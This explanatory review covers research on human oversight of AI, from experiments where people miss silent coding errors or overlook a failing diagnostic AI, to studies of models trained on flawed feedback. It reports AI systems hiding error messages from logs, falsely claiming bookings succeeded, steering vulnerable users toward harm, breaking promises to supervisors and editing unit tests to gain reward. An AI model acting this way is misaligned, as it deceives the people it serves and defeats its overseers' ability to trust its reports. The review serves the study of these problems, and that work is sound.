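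Between the rounds, the researchers showed participants how their first three functions had actually performed. Participants checked about as often afterwards, going beyond the required checks in 91 per cent of tasks, compared with 92 per cent before. But they recognised the error in 54 per cent of cases, up from 31 per cent. One participant, who had expected to pass all three, concluded that there might be "a trap in the questions" and looked harder. Practice may explain part of the improvement. Developers outside a laboratory seldom get this kind of feedback, because it has to come from someone who already knows where the silent errors are.

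Participants also wore smart glasses that recorded where they looked and a watch that measured their heart rate and breathing. The heart and breathing measures did not reliably distinguish correct functions from faulty ones, or the errors people fixed from those they missed, and eye movements were not dependable either. The clearest sign was a lack of typing, perhaps because participants were reading and thinking. They spent 62 per cent of the time not typing on tasks where they fixed the silent error, and 43 per cent on tasks where they did not. The measurements covered whole tasks, so averaging could have hidden a brief moment of doubt, but they give little support to the idea that a sensor could detect errors a programmer has half noticed.

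### What a visible failure does to the next task

Before this experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues had interviewed twelve regular users of AI. Several said they had realised how little they were checking only when something went visibly wrong. One had let an AI's references pass until it cited a nonexistent article, which, the user said, "snapped me out of it." If crashes regularly have this effect, they also make people more likely to find silent errors, and the probabilities of noticing the two kinds of error rise and fall together.

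In the programming experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came immediately after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when one correct function came in between. A visible error seems to make people more alert until the next success, but all eleven of the later cases came from six people. The two groups also had different tasks, and some silent errors are nine times as easy to fix as others, though the difference remained after adjusting for this.

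The counts are slightly inconsistent. The two groups contain 13 fixed errors in total, but the paper's overall rate of 40 per cent for silent errors that followed a visible one implies 14 of 35. If the missing case belongs to the smaller group, that group's rate doubles from 9 to 18 per cent. The 40 per cent rate was also almost the same as the 39 per cent for silent errors that came before the visible one. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive, and it would be unwise to draw strong conclusions from it.

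If the effect is real, it adds to the problems with training on corrections. In the worked example, training soon removes nearly all the crashes. Without crashes to prompt the developer to read more closely, h for silent errors would fall below its starting value.

### Overruling an AI without noticing that it is failing

A programmer who misses single bugs might still notice that an agent has become less reliable over time. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students. Each listened to 40 recordings of heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal, with a recommendation from an AI system. The researchers told them that the system had been right 96 per cent of the time in earlier validation. In the experiment, it was right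 for 90 per cent of the first ten recordings, 60 per cent of the second ten, 50 per cent of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as a further sign of a malfunction.

With the AI's help, participants labelled 81 per cent of recordings correctly in the first block and 58 per cent in the last. Each recording had only two possible labels, and every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so participants overruled 58 per cent of those recommendations and followed the other 42 per cent.

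Yet when the researchers asked about the experience afterwards, only six of the 48 participants (12.5 per cent) mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When asked directly whether anything about it had changed, 18 (37.5 per cent) said that it had got worse. Even this may overstate how many noticed, because no group worked with a system that stayed reliable, and some people might have said the same about one.

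In the last block, the doctors overruled enough recommendations to give an AI system that learned from them plenty of corrections, but a hospital that relied on the doctors to report a malfunction would have heard from only about one in eight. People can evidently disagree with a system in case after case without concluding that the system is at fault.

Participants also overruled correct recommendations. In the first block, following every recommendation would have given 90 per cent accuracy, but participants reached only 81 per cent. They must therefore have rejected between 10 and 21 per cent of the correct recommendations, depending on how many of the wrong ones they caught. Because only one recommendation in ten was wrong, a system trained on those reactions would have received far more false alarms than justified corrections.

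### Why forming a judgment first did not help

Half of the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the AI's recommendation, a procedure psychologists call cognitive forcing. This should suit a scheme that depends on surprise, because someone who has already committed to "abnormal" has a definite expectation, which a recommendation of "normal" violates.

The researchers predicted that this group would do better, but overall it did not, and in the last block it did worse, getting 52 per cent correct against 65 per cent for those who saw the recommendation first. A loss of confidence may explain this. The accuracy of the group's first answers, given without help, did not decline significantly over the four blocks, but their confidence in those answers fell, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Participants had been told that the system was 96 per cent accurate,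 so when it kept disagreeing with them, many seem to have decided that they were the ones making mistakes.

Schlicker and colleagues offer this explanation tentatively. If it is right, people noticed the mismatch but misjudged what it meant, so the error went uncorrected. The same thing happens when a developer expects a total of zero, sees $40 and thinks "I must have misunderstood the charges." Giving people firmer expectations won't help much if they abandon them whenever the machine's output differs from them.

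Every participant went through the four blocks in the same order, so accuracy could also have dropped because people were tired or because the later recordings were harder. The steady accuracy of the unaided answers counts against both explanations, though only 24 people gave such answers. The order is a harder problem for the complete failure, which came last, after twenty recordings in which the AI was right only about half the time. By then people had got used to disagreeing with it, and a sudden drop from 90 per cent to zero might have alarmed more of them. The mismatched pictures also appeared only in the last block, so the experiment cannot separate their effect from that of the AI's errors.

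### Errors that only show up in the totals

In the heart-sound experiment, a doctor could hear that a particular recommendation was wrong, but some errors can't be detected from any single case. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran two experiments on such an error with a total of 223 physicians.

In the first experiment, 105 physicians treated 60 imaginary patients with an imaginary disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels did not predict how well the drug worked, since 70 per cent of patients in both groups recovered with it and 20 per cent without it.

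Afterwards, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates. They gave an average rating of 69.5 for the patients labelled highly sensitive and 51 for the others, although they had watched all 60 outcomes.

The label led physicians to treat the two groups differently, which produced some of the apparent evidence for it. Physicians gave the drug to 89 per cent of the "highly sensitive" patients but only 56 per cent of the others. Since the drug worked, about 19 of the 30 patients in the first group would have recovered, compared with about 14 of the 30 in the second. A physician who compared only the number of recoveries would therefore have thought the label was correct. To find the error, the physician had to compare treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other, and do the same for untreated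 patients, but on average only about three "highly sensitive" patients went untreated.

The second experiment, with 118 physicians, used a drug that did nothing, so 70 per cent of patients recovered whether they received it or not. The correct effectiveness rating was now zero, but the physicians gave average ratings of 67.6 for patients labelled highly sensitive and 47.2 for the rest. They had left about 25 patients untreated on average, about 18 of whom would have recovered anyway, so they had evidence that patients often recovered without the drug. The AI's label explains the 20-point gap between the groups but perhaps not why both ratings were high, because earlier research found that people overrate useless treatments when most patients recover regardless, and neither experiment included patients without a label.

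Physicians had little reason to be surprised in these sessions. A "less sensitive" patient who recovers does not contradict the label, which means only that recovery is less likely. An agent that rounds fees up slightly too often or recommends one supplier slightly too much also gives people little reason for surprise, because each action is plausible and only someone who counts the actions will find that the pattern is wrong.

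The conditions were artificial. Vinas and colleagues recruited the physicians through an online survey platform that takes people's word for their profession. The instructions did not say whether anyone had tested the AI, and many participants may have reasonably assumed it had been validated. In the first experiment, those who thought the AI more reliable were not measurably more influenced by its labels. A doctor who knew the disease would also have had more information than a label and a list of recoveries.

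That last point may explain why studies disagree about expertise. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which convincing explanations of wrong AI advice reduced accuracy by about 21 per cent, but not among physicians. Medical students deferred to the wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. Programming skill also helped in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the silent errors and beginners fixed 17 per cent, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no difference.

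In the heart-sound experiment, by contrast, experience had no measurable effect, though almost half of the participants had none. The physicians treating an imaginary disease had practised for more than ten years on average but made the same mistakes as members of the public in an earlier study. Expertise seems to help more when it lets people know what the right answer should look like than when they have to work out from a series of outcomes that the source of advice is unreliable.

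### Does a good record sharpen attention or dull it?

The robot-arm experiment by Wang and colleagues counts against the idea that people relax as a machine improves. People missed 2.8 per cent of the corrections that the good robot needed and 11.3 per cent of those that the poor one needed. The researchers had expected people to trust the good robot and therefore overlook more of its failures.

That prediction agrees with older research on automation complacency, which Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed in 2010. According to Dissanayake and colleagues' summary of this research, people monitor reliable automation less closely and can become less able to step in when it fails. One AI user they interviewed said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

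The disagreement matters for training. Complacency would make h fall as an agent improves, so corrections would make the agent's progress look greater than it is. The robot-arm result would make h rise, so corrections would make progress look smaller than it is, and people would be most likely to catch the last few errors.

The timing of the corrections fits the suggestion by Wang and colleagues that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard. When the robot took a direct path, or one that made its goal obvious, people stepped in with about 15 per cent of the path still to go if the robot was good, but only about 5 per cent if it was poor. They apparently waited with the poor robot to see whether it would recover. Some of the missed corrections may therefore have been attempts that came too late, by people who had seen the error perfectly well. (The researchers treated each trial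 as independent when they tested these differences, which probably makes the timing results look more certain than they are.)

High expectations cannot be the whole explanation, however. Under the contrast model of surprise, a failure by the good robot, which happens a quarter of the time, would have a surprise score of log₂(1 + 0.75 − 0.25), or about 0.58. A failure by the poor robot would score zero because it is the most likely outcome. Yet people corrected 89 per cent of the poor robot's failures, because the experimenters had asked them to watch every movement and compare the colour of the shape with the colour of the hole. This was closer to systematic review than to waiting for a surprise, and the result shows how well people do when checking is their only job and each check takes only a glance.

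How visible the errors were probably mattered even more. The robot headed for a hole of the wrong colour in half of its failures and missed the holes altogether in the other half. Anyone could tell that this was wrong, whatever they had been told about the robot's accuracy. The participants listening to heart sounds also had high expectations of their AI, but they could not be sure of the right answer and often deferred to it. A strong record may make people more surprised by an error when they can see for themselves what is right, but make them trust their own judgment less when they cannot. None of these experiments varied reliability and visibility together, so this is a conjecture.

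People also probably had no reason to become complacent. The good robot set off towards a failure in one trial out of four, which constantly reminded them to pay attention, and the session had to fit into roughly an hour of standing. People missed more corrections in the first half than in the second, which suggests that they were still learning the task. The difference between the robots persisted when the researchers left out the first 32 of the 64 trials.

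The effort of correcting the robot might also explain why people let some failures go. People with the poor robot had to correct it in up to 48 trials, compared with 16 for the good one, and each correction meant pushing a mechanical arm. The miss rate was higher in the first half, which is evidence against simple fatigue, but people could have decided to save effort from the start.

The two findings can both be true if a good record makes people look less often but react more sharply when they do look. Suppose the robot-arm figures give the chance that a person who is watching corrects a failure, 97.2 per cent for the good robot and 88.7 per cent for the poor one. If people watched the good robot 91 per cent as often as the poor one, the two effects would cancel out. If they watched it any less than that, the good robot's failures would be more likely to go uncorrected. A developer who stops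 reading an agent's code after a month of good work has reduced watching by far more than 9 per cent.

Even when people watched constantly, their silence was weaker evidence of success for the poor robot than for the good one. The poor robot was going to fail in 75 per cent of trials, and people missed 11.3 per cent of those failures, or 8.5 per cent of all trials. They also left alone 98 per cent of its successes, or 24.5 per cent of all trials. About 26 per cent of its uncorrected movements were therefore failures, compared with about 1 per cent for the good robot. Treating silence as approval would do little harm to a learner with the good robot, but with the poor one the learner would count a failure as a success in about one of every four uncorrected movements.

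Wang and colleagues give different figures for this share, 7.1 per cent for the good robot and 4.1 per cent for the poor one. They advise developers of learning algorithms to rely less on silence when a robot is highly competent. Their figures do not follow from the experiment's rates of missed and unnecessary corrections, whether averaged over all trials or person by person. Those rates support relying more on silence when a robot is highly competent, at least for errors as easy to see as these.

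### Going along with a choice that was not wrong

Supervisors can also approve an agent's work when there is no error to find. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial that Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin published in October 2026, studied how experts handle decisions that have more than one reasonable answer. The trial tested the assumption that experts still make the decisions that matter when an agent writes the code and does the calculations, according to Anthropic's summary, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026).

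*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes an experiment in which fifty professional analysts used Claude Code to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended whether to expand or end it. The analysts faced four choices about method. One was whether to measure a farm's productivity by its crop per hectare or by its yield relative to operating costs. Another was whether to compare farms' results after adjusting for known differences, or to compare how much the farms inside and outside the programme had changed over time.

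For each choice, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, the agent had instructions to argue honestly for that option, never to falsify data, and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way. The analysts did not know about the coin flips or the instructions.

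Participants chose the agent's side in 86 per cent of the decisions about method. A coin flip had assigned that side, so they would have chosen it about 50 per cent of the time if the agent had no influence. Participants who had already taken a side when the agent disagreed were 53 percentage points more likely to switch than those whose agent agreed with them. A coin flip also assigned the agent's side on the final recommendation, but this had a smaller effect of 17 points, which was not statistically significant. However, the decisions about method fed into the recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's assigned preferences on those four decisions predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common recommendation.

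The researchers deliberately picked options that a competent analyst could defend, so nobody who accepted crop per hectare overlooked a mistake. Herdagdelen and colleagues point out that research on overreliance usually studies advice that is right or wrong, which makes it possible to say when a person should have rejected it. This trial had no such standard. The 86 per cent measures influence; it is not a miss rate, and it does not show that these analysts would have accepted a faulty calculation. Going along with a reasonable suggestion may even be sensible for someone who has no strong view and an hour to finish the job.

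When the analysts explained their choices afterwards, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. This resembles choice blindness, except that the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately and seemed less aware of why they had made them. The trial cannot show whether the agent persuaded them or they let it decide.

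Such agreement is also misleading when an agent learns from people's reactions. Suppose a company wants to find out whether analysts prefer crop per hectare or yield relative to costs, so it trains the agent on which of its choices they accept. When the agent pushes the first option, analysts accept it 86 per cent of the time. If they accept the second just as often when the agent pushes that instead, they correct both choices at the same rate, and training leaves the agent with whichever preference it started with. The company could then truthfully report that analysts approve of the agent's methods, even though they would have approved of the alternative just as often.

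The trial had weaknesses. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, as KIberblick notes, and two of the three work for the company whose agent they tested. The trial also doesn't establish how much the analysts gained by relying on the agent instead of their own judgment. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, says that 55 per cent of analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6 per cent of those done with it, and that the median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. The researchers did not assign people to these two groups at random, so other differences between the analysts may explain part of the gap. If the agent accounts for most of it, analysts who deferred to the agent would often have avoided their own mistakes, which makes it harder to persuade people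 to defer less.

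## Language models trained on the approval of people who miss errors

The analysts in that trial approved of whichever method the agent recommended, but the agent did not learn from their approval. When a company trains a model on people's judgements, the model can learn from the mistaken ones too. In most research on this problem, evaluators rate or compare outputs. They judge every output they receive, so they should catch more errors than a developer who waits for something odd, but they often see only part of what an agent did.

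### Rewarding what seems to have happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what a model learns from evaluators with a limited view. They start with an evaluator who compares two attempts at a task and picks the better one. Each attempt has a return, G, the total value of what the agent did. An evaluator who sees everything prefers attempt A to attempt B with probability

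P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[G(A) − G(B)]))

where β measures how reliably the evaluator picks the better attempt. Since this probability depends only on the difference between the two returns, enough comparisons reveal the return of every attempt, up to a constant that makes no difference to which behaviour is best.

Now suppose the evaluator sees only an observation, such as a log, that several attempts could have produced. The evaluator forms a belief about what happened and judges the log by the average return of the attempts that might have produced it. Lang and colleagues call this average G_obs. A training method that assumes the evaluator saw everything will learn G_obs instead of G, however many comparisons it collects, and reinforcement learning will then produce the behaviour that looks best to the evaluator.

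Suppose an evaluator sees that a billing function passed its tests and thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that it handles refunds properly. If a proper function is worth 1 and a faulty one 0, the evaluator values both at 0.9. Lang and colleagues measure the two possible mistakes separately:

- overestimation error: E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)
- underestimation error: E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)

The faulty function has an overestimation error of 0.9, and the proper one has an underestimation error of 0.1.

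These errors define two ways training can go wrong, both relative to the behaviour that is truly best. In deceptive inflation, the agent's behaviour looks better than the best behaviour and causes more overestimation on average. In overjustification, the agent's behaviour is actually worse but causes less underestimation, because the agent gives up real value to make a good impression. Lang and colleagues compare this to a student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an advisor describing last week's work in detail. The advisor ends up well informed, but they have no time left to plan the next steps.

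Their main theorem assumes that each attempt always produces the same observation. If the behaviour that looks best is not truly best, and the truly best behaviour does not look best, then the behaviour that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This follows because the apparent return minus the true return equals E⁺ − E⁻. The behaviour that looks best has a higher apparent return and a lower true return than the truly best behaviour, so it must have a higher E⁺ (more overestimation) or a lower E⁻ (less underestimation). In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) state the result as a minimum: the evaluator's errors must favour the worse behaviour by at least as much as the true return it gives up.

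Neither definition requires intent, so an agent that picked up a habit by trial and error can show deceptive inflation as easily as one that planned it.

### Two ways to read a clean log

Lang and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an agent that installs software while the evaluator reads the log. The agent has installed a driver, which is worth 1 point, and can now stop or try to install a package that depends on it. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also switch off error messages so that a failure does not appear in the log, but a hidden failure subtracts 1 point more than an open one. Successes appear in the log either way. When the log has no line about the package, the evaluator cannot tell whether the agent never tried to install it or hid a failure.

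If the installation works half the time, the paper's formulas give these returns, depending on how strongly the evaluator suspects that a clean log hides a failure:

| What the agent does next | True return | Apparent return at 50% suspicion | Apparent return at 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Installs, errors shown | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs, errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

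An evaluator who suspects a hidden failure behind half of all clean logs values a clean log at −2, halfway between 1 for stopping and −5 for a hidden failure. An open failure scores −4, so hiding it raises the agent's apparent return by 2. Training therefore favours hiding errors, which is called deceptive inflation. It favours showing them only when the evaluator suspects a hidden failure behind more than five-sixths of clean logs, and few people are that suspicious. Lang and colleagues trained agents on the choices of a simulated evaluator, and the agents switched from hiding errors to showing them at exactly the level of suspicion the theory predicted.

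Too much suspicion causes a different problem, called overjustification. If the installation works only 10 per cent of the time, the agent should stop, which has a return of 1. But an evaluator with 90 per cent suspicion values the resulting clean log at −4.4. The agent looks better if it attempts the installation openly, which has a true return of −2.5, because the evaluator can see from the failure in the log that the agent hid nothing. When success is this unlikely, no level of suspicion makes stopping look best.

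In a companion example, the agent can install a package that leaves no trace in the log when it works and an error message when it does not. A successful installation adds 5 to the payoff, and a failure subtracts 1. The agent can also request a detailed log, which proves that the installation worked but subtracts 1 because the evaluator dislikes reading it. The installation again works half the time, but this time the evaluator's trust matters. Trust here is the probability they assign to the package having been installed when the log is clean.

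| What the agent does | True return | Apparent return at 90% trust | Apparent return at 10% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs with the normal log | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Installs with the detailed log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A trusting evaluator gives the agent credit for an installation that never took place, so the agent learns to do nothing. If the evaluator's trust is below 30 per cent, the agent learns to produce the detailed log instead. Installing with the normal log is the best option, but it doesn't look best to the evaluator at any level of trust.

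Surprise-based correction resembles the trusting evaluator, since a clean log gives a developer no reason to react. It should therefore lead to deceptive inflation more often than to overjustification. If the best result an agent can get is no reaction, it gains nothing by looking thorough, unless the developer would be surprised not to see a success message. An agent that switches off its error messages, as in the driver example, also lowers h, the probability that the developer notices its failures.

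An evaluator who knew exactly how often the agent hid failures, and reasoned perfectly, would judge it correctly on average. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. The evaluator would also have to update that estimate as the agent's behavior changed during training.

### What a learner can recover

A training method could instead account for the evaluator's limited view. In the companion example this solves the problem completely, provided the method is given the evaluator's level of trust in a clean log. It can calculate the value of doing nothing from logs with only one possible explanation. If doing nothing is worth 0 and an evaluator with 90 per cent trust values a clean log at 4.5, a quiet success must be worth 4.5 / 0.9 = 5. An evaluator with 10 per cent trust values the same log at 0.5, which gives the same result, 0.5 / 0.1 = 5.

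The same approach fails in the driver example, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages. The evaluator's choices show only the average value of these two cases. If the evaluator thinks both equally likely and values the log at 11, each could be worth 11, or success with messages on could be worth 1 and success with messages off 21. A method that settled on the second pair of values would teach the agent to switch messages off. No number of further comparisons would rule out the second pair, because an evaluator with either pair would make the same choices. Lang and colleagues call this remaining uncertainty the ambiguity.

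Lang and colleagues tested the method on four versions of the two examples in which ordinary training led to the wrong behaviour. The method found the right behaviour in three of them when it was given the simulated evaluator's beliefs. In the fourth, where the installation worked half the time and the evaluator had 50 per cent suspicion, the agent still hid errors. The researchers attributed one of the three successes to luck, because their theory predicted ambiguity there too.

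In practice, the evaluator's beliefs would have to be estimated. Lang and colleagues prove that small mistakes about these beliefs cause only small mistakes about the return, as long as there is no ambiguity. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), a later paper on the same problem, offers a guarantee that holds only if the assumed model covers the evaluator's actual beliefs, and it treats ordinary training from human feedback as a case where the model does not. Applying the method to surprise-based correction would require knowing whether a silent developer had read the billing page, skimmed it or never opened it.

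An evaluator who sees everything may still judge too early. *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes Lang and colleagues' problem from misprediction, in which users rate a conversation without knowing how acting on it will turn out. For example, a developer might read and approve every line of a billing function, and learn only at the end of the year that the accounts do not balance.

### Three reasons a model can look better than it is

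The theory describes the behaviour that training ends up with, not how the model gets there. At least three processes could produce deceptive inflation, and they have different consequences for anyone who hopes to catch the errors:

| Process | How it could affect the refund bug | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection of unnoticed errors | The bug stays because people rarely notice it, while training removes the crashes. | The bug is as easy to spot as it was before training, but makes up more of the remaining errors. |
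| Learned persuasion | The agent describes the wrong total in a way that makes it seem normal. | People notice the bug more often when they see the code without the agent's description. |
| Pursuit of the grader's approval | The agent ignores refunds when it expects nobody to check them. | The agent starts subtracting refunds once it believes that someone will check. |

A model may learn to persuade people because training selects the explanations they accept, even if the model has no representation of being graded.

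### More approval for answers that are no better

The best evidence from real people comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). The researchers tested whether ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's mistakes harder to catch, without anyone designing it to do so. They used two small models, far weaker than today's, and compared people's judgements of each one before and after RLHF.

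One model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and writing an argument for its choice. The researchers trained two versions of it, each to score highly with a different reward model. The first reward model was built from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two chatbots, and the second from people's judgements of similar arguments. Thirty-five evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes for each question and could consult the passage.

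The other model wrote programs. There were too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so Wen and colleagues rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. This was a realistic stand-in for human judgement because evaluators in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and the reward correlated with an evaluator's judgement almost as strongly as a second evaluator's judgement did (0.59 and 0.63). Ten students with Python experience then had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task and paid evaluators more for correct judgements.

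| Training reward | Change in approval | Wrong judgements by evaluators | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), which discusses the first result, compares the 9.4-point gain in approval with a 1.8-point fall in correctness. In the second row, evaluators did worse than chance after the model was trained. They tried at least as hard as before, using the full three minutes on questions both times and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

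The last column covers only the cases that the model got wrong both before and after training. For the questions, this separates selection from persuasion, because each question had just two answers and a model that was wrong both times must have chosen the same wrong answer. Evaluators accepted that answer more often after training, which selection among errors cannot explain, so the difference must lie in the arguments. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, and its invented evidence could be irrelevant. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more plausible. In one case it made up statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

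The result for programs is harder to interpret, because two wrong programs can contain different errors. Training can raise the share of errors that people miss just by making the easily spotted ones rarer. In the earlier worked example, the developer misses 58 per cent of errors at the start and 93 per cent after five rounds of training, although neither type of error becomes harder to spot. Wen and colleagues saw signs of the same process. Evaluators often looked first for code that would crash on unusual inputs, and the trained model made fewer mistakes of that kind. Its wrong programs could also pass all of the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote. In one example, only the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator tried, although it passed just 26.8 per cent of the benchmark's tests and the earlier model's program passed 58.3 per cent.

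The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. The reward depended only on two automatic tests, so it could not have favoured code because it confused people, even though the result looks like concealment. Such code may have become more common because it tended to appear in programs that passed, as with the traits that Soubki and colleagues tracked through training.

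When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models' wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the problem.

These evaluators had to judge every output and knew that it might be wrong. A developer who reacts only to surprises has less reason to look for errors, so the same arguments would probably be at least as persuasive to them, though the experiment does not measure the difference.

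### A booking that failed out of sight

Users who rate a chatbot often know less about what it has done than a paid evaluator does. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when a company trains a chatbot on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Another language model played the users and gave the ratings, partly because exposing real people to some of the chatbot's behaviour would have been unethical.

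In one set of conversations, the user asks the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returns an error. The user cannot see it and tends to give a bad rating if the chatbot mentions it. This closely resembles Lang and colleagues' driver example. Williams and colleagues started with a model that had undergone safety training and almost always behaved well. Within a few rounds it learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if it had never tried to book anything, or to talk them out of the trip, in one case by asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in that weather.

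The researchers then used a different AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from learning to falsely claim that bookings had succeeded, which users would eventually have discovered. Instead, it learned to discourage them from booking. A user who decides not to book will not later discover a failed booking, so this behaviour is less likely to surprise anyone.

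The chatbot could also learn to treat users differently. In conversations modelled on therapy, the researchers designed some users to be gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and these users gave good ratings when it encouraged harmful wishes. Even when these vulnerable users made up only 2 per cent of the total, the chatbot learned to identify them from what it knew about them and encourage their harmful wishes, while it gave the others sensible advice. Standard tests of flattery and toxicity showed no change in this model. At that share, someone who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would have a 13 per cent chance of finding no vulnerable user.

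The false bookings work by persuading the user of something untrue. The chatbot could have learned to encourage dependent people without any notion of a rating, even though this targeting may look like pursuit of approval. When the researchers let it write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user and rarely gave openly harmful motives. This does not settle whether it was pursuing approval, because a model's written reasoning is not a reliable guide to what drives it.

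The researchers designed the simulated users, so the experiment shows how training on such ratings affects a model, but not how often real people give them. People do reward some of the same behaviour. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites evidence that evaluators tend to prefer answers that match their beliefs, and notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o in April 2025 because of excessive flattery.

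A more recent experiment supports the idea that the evaluator's limited view is part of the cause. Li and colleagues, who restated the theorem about deceptive inflation, trained small models to play roles, answer questions by searching and shop on a simulated website. The models developed several kinds of deception when training rewarded mainly the final result. The researchers then trained a monitor model to read everything the agent had done and report deception. A third model checked the reports, and the agent lost reward for each report that this model upheld. The method reduced deception in the role-playing task by 26.0 per cent more than the best alternative, and raised success without deception by up to 39.8 per cent in the other tasks. Unlike the fixed filter in the booking experiment, the monitor kept learning as the agent changed. In theory, the method makes honesty the agent's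 best strategy only if the penalty exceeds what the agent gains from the evaluator's errors, and if the third model is accurate enough to rank true reports above false ones.

### Acting on a belief about the grader

Approval-seeking is hard to detect from a model's behavior, because a model that acts to please its grader behaves the same as one that acts to help the user whenever the grader rewards helpful work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) distinguishes the two by changing what the model believes about its grader. The paper defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

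The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on its own set of thousands of invented articles, memos and papers. In one set, for example, the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and users preferred single ones. The other set reversed these preferences. If the model's behaviour is mainly directed at pleasing the grader, its style should follow the grader's supposed preference in both copies. The researchers gave the grader and users opposite preferences because a model trained only on the grader's preference might treat it as the users' preference too. They also kept the preference out of the prompt because a capable model might detect that it was being tested.

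The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), applies this method to four snapshots of OpenAI's model o3, taken during reinforcement learning for capabilities and before any safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the later snapshots followed the grader more than the earlier ones. This increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two. When the documents instead described conflicts among users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law, the model's choices changed comparatively little over training.

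The researchers also tested honesty by having the model promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then giving it a task it could finish only by using that tool. When the documents said that the grader rewarded finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, the late snapshot broke its promise 87 per cent of the time. With the two preferences reversed, it did so 9 per cent of the time. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The late snapshot had broken its promise about as often before reading any documents as it did in the 87 per cent case, so its behaviour changed mainly because of the belief that the grader rewarded honesty.

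Training on a flawed grader can strengthen this tendency. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on programming tasks in which unit tests decided the reward, and both learned to edit the tests. A version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferred style by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. A version of Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. A model could learn to cheat without seeking reward, for example by skipping difficult tests out of habit. But these two seem to have learned something broader than a single trick, because the documents never mentioned editing tests.

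Højmark and colleagues checked the method by training models to please a particular party and then trying to identify that party from the models' behaviour. This mostly worked, though a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations. The evidence from o3 comes from a single training run, and training on the documents might have changed the model in other ways.

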